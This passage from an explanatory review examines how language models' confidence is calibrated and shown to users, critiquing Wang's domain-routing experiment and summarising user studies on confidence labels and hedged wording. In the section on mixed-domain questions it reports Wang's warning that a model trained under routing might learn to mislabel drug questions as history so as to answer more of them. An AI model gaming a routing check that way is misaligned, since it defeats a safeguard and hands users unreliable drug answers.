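Showing models their scores made no significant difference to the failure rate (p = 0.90). Adding instructions to the scores significantly lowered the rate by nine percentage points (p = 0.0004), and routing then lowered it by another 37 percentage points. Wang therefore overstates the result by concluding in the abstract that only an outside constraint works.

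### What the routing achieved

Some of that drop follows from the definition, because a part that the model hands over can't count as a failure, whether or not the model would have got it right. A program that flipped a coin to decide whether to hand over each weak-domain part would halve the rate without using any information about the model, and one that handed over every such part would bring it to zero.

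Routing reduced the models' right answers by more than a third, from 32.4% of all parts to 21.0%, and their wrong answers by more than half. Compared with the first condition, the program handed over another 44.1% of the parts, and the models would have answered about a quarter of these correctly (11.4/44.1). The models were right on 46% of the parts they kept. If the program had chosen at random, that share would have stayed at about 36%, so the domain record did provide useful information.

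But the program didn't choose much better than the models had. When the models saw their scores, with or without instructions, about 27% of the extra parts they handed over would have been right, by the same calculation. The program handed over far more. The comparison is rough, because these are averages over 11 models whose answers may have changed between conditions. Still, firmer instructions might have achieved much the same as the program.

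A low confident failure rate also doesn't mean that the remaining answers are reliable. The rate leaves out errors in the stronger domains, and 54% of the answers that the models still gave under routing were wrong. The rule also identifies weak domains by comparing them with the model's other domains, so a model that was right about 95% of the time in every domain could still have four weak ones, and the program would stop it from answering in them.

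Whether routing helps depends on who or what takes over. Wang's figure of 75.3% for the whole system's success assumes that every handed-over part gets a right answer. In a separate check on 540 such parts, the people and tools that took over were right only 50.2% of the time. At that accuracy, routing raised success from 37% to 47%. The same figures imply that the models would have got about 30% of the handed-over parts right themselves, so routing helps whenever the person or tool does better than that. A pharmacist should easily do better on drug questions than the nurse's model, which gets half of them wrong.

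Wang also compared routing by domain with methods that use a signal from the single answer. With the same share of parts handed over, routing by domain brought the weak-domain failure rate to 0%, while a confidence threshold brought it to 31.7%. Routing by domain scores 0% by construction, because it hands over every weak-domain part. A threshold also hands over likely errors in the stronger domains, which the weak-domain failure rate doesn't count. The comparison therefore can't show that the record works better than the signal from the single answer. Counting the errors in all domains would make it fair.

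The size of the headline drop is uncertain too. The paper mostly gives it as 76%, but as 62% in a comparison with other benchmarks and as 53% to 61% under three definitions of a weak domain. The failure rates it lists for individual models without information average 0.655, not 0.600, and the main chart's labels give the number of models as both 10 and 16. About 28% of the experiment's results were missing because calls to the models failed. Counting missing results as wrong answers reduces the drop to about 55%, and one adjustment for results that aren't missing at random reduces it to as low as 12%. When Wang let five models pick their words by a weighted random draw, on a smaller set of tasks, their average failure rate without information was 0.38, compared with 0.71 in the main run. Routing still lowered it by 44% to 96%.

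Some other evidence supports the finding that models don't act on information about themselves. Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, reports that most models on its MetaLoop benchmark gave usable signals of their own uncertainty but failed to act on them, and that only one model did both well. But Barkan and colleagues found that some models declined more work after seeing their own failures. Wang's models were given a summary of their scores, while Barkan's saw the failed attempts themselves, which may matter. Wang's description of the data also mentions a control with false scores, which could show whether the models were using the scores at all, but the results don't include it.

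### Questions that mix domains

Some questions draw on two domains at once, such as when regulators first warned against combining two particular medicines. If models could judge their chances on such questions well, that would be a good reason to let them apply the record themselves. Wang tested this with 112 tasks covering all 28 pairs of the eight domains, asking each model before each task how likely it was to succeed. Every model had an average confidence above 73% but got fewer than 54% of the tasks right, so each was overconfident by at least 19 percentage points.

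Wang's headline measure makes the problem look larger. It takes the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on each mixed task and subtracts the gap for the task's main domain alone. The text and table both give scores from 0.434 to 0.758, though the table lists only 12 of the 16 models, one of which attempted just 61 tasks. But when a model attempts a task once, its actual accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so a model that correctly states 50% would miss by 50 points every time. If the gap for the main domain is an average over many questions, which the formula doesn't make clear, even a well-calibrated model would score badly. The plain comparison of confidence with accuracy avoids this.

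Questions that mix domains would also be difficult for a program. If the nurse's model must get both a historical fact and a drug fact right, and its errors in the two are independent, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. But the errors may not be independent, and combining two kinds of knowledge can itself be difficult. In Wang's tasks, the excess gap averaged 0.73 when a task combined language with social situations, but 0.22 when it combined procedures with social situations. The developer could keep a separate record for each pair of domains, but 20 domains make 190 pairs, most of which would have few graded answers. Nobody seems to have checked whether multiplying two domain accuracies predicts success better than the model's own estimate.

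These results favour having a language model identify which domains a question touches and a program look up the figures and do the arithmetic. Wang warns that models could learn to exploit a routing system. A model trained with the program in place might learn to label drug questions as history if that let it answer more of them, so having a separate model do the labelling would be safer.

### What users make of confidence

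Accurate figures help the nurse only if she understands them and can act better as a result. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models convey their confidence to users. The study tested 301 people with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

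People who read ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's token probability. In these cases, people's confidence came much closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

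Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They mostly accepted the model's answer, and when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They had learned when to doubt the model but had nothing better to rely on. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar results. In one, confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but not the quality of their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. A hedge is more useful to someone who can check another source, such as a nurse who can read the drug label.

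The largest recent experiment found much weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people also saw a confidence label, a more prominent bubble with the same information, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with hedged or confident wording. The percentage was either 85% or 30%, and either figure could appear with a right or wrong answer.

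People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Signs of high confidence raised the average from 3.62 to 3.77. Somebody who read 85% and 30% as the chances of being right would have rated those answers about two points apart. Right answers scored only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, so most people couldn't judge the content either. After they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator didn't affect their trust in the chatbot.

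Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. They wanted to know where the number came from, which would at least be easy to explain if it came from a count of past answers.

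Indicators may have larger effects in real use than the small ones found in the experiment. Participants saw one static picture and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study a label. None of the indicators showed how often the chatbot had been right before.

### Putting a corrected figure into words

Developers who correct confidence with a program still have to show it to users, and a model's wording may contradict the new figure. If a curve lowers a drug answer from 60% to 20%, the text may still read as though the model were sure. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, propose a way to rewrite the answer to match:

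1. Language models read the original answer and estimate how likely a reader would think it is to be right. Their estimates give an average and a measure of how much readers would agree.
2. A Platt curve fitted to graded answers corrects the average and leaves the measure of agreement unchanged.
3. A program searches a list of hedging phrases, each with its own average and spread of perceived confidence, for those closest to the corrected figures.
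4. A language model rewrites the answer using these phrases.

The method can also start from token probabilities or from agreement between repeated answers. Yeh and colleagues tested it on five open models, using exam questions, reading comprehension questions and questions about common misconceptions. On questions like those used for fitting, its best results were a 58% reduction in calibration error and a 66% reduction in a measure of how much a reader would have to change their belief after learning whether the answer was right.

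This arrangement lets a program apply the record while a model chooses the words. Yeh and colleagues fit the curve to a set of graded answers, so a developer could fit a separate curve for each domain to make the wording reflect the record in that domain. The list of phrases is the weak point, because language models, not people, scored how confident each phrase sounds. A phrase scored at 20% may sound like 50% to a nurse, and the people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed couldn't agree even on what a percentage means.

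### "I am often wrong on questions like this"

A model could tell the user its record in the domain instead of giving a percentage for each answer. Telling the nurse "Half of my answers on drug interactions have been wrong" would give her an easily understood warning about the whole subject, though it wouldn't help her choose which answers to check, as a percentage for each one could.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) came close to comparing the two kinds of message. In the study, 1,224 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a date again. They made a guess, saw the prediction of a machine-learning model (not a language model) and then made a final choice. Everyone also saw the model's accuracy on past cases, given as 60% or 90%, and its confidence in each prediction, which was between 50% and 80% for some groups and between 80%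 and 100% for others.

The table gives the effects before people had learned anything about the model's performance, in standard deviations. It covers the half of the participants whose model went on to get 55% of the first 20 cases right:

| What people did | High instead of low confidence | 90% instead of 60% past accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the predictions were right | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Switched to the model's prediction | 0.15, could be chance | 0.17 |
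| Reported trusting the model | No clear effect | 0.37 |

Confidence had a larger effect on what people believed about a prediction, while past accuracy had a larger effect on how much they said they trusted the model. Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that accuracy also matters more for whether people follow the model, but the two effects on switching were almost the same size in this group. The difference was clearer after the first 20 cases, when people learned how often the model had been right on them. Although 20 cases are a very short record, that figure then influenced people's trust and their willingness to follow the model more than the model's confidence did.

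It is encouraging that people used the past accuracy at all. Kahneman and Tversky's participants mostly ignored the share of engineers in a group once they had read a description of one person, and a fluent answer from a chatbot might similarly lead people to ignore its past accuracy. But the accuracy figure in this experiment covered all cases, so people couldn't use it to trust the model more on one kind of case than on another.

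In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested something closer to a domain record by telling people how an AI system performed on particular groups of cases. Their studies with 225 people found that such descriptions can improve the accuracy of people and AI working together. The tasks were spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. This supports telling users where a system is weak, but the systems tested didn't write answers.

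No published experiment seems to have compared the two messages for a language model. One could give nurses the same drug answers with a percentage for each answer, a statement of the model's record on drug interactions, both, or neither, and let them choose whether to spend time opening the drug label. The experiment would measure how many errors they catch and how many labels they open needlessly. Another group could see a message combining the counts, such as "Half of my answers on drug interactions have been wrong, but four in five of those like this one were right."
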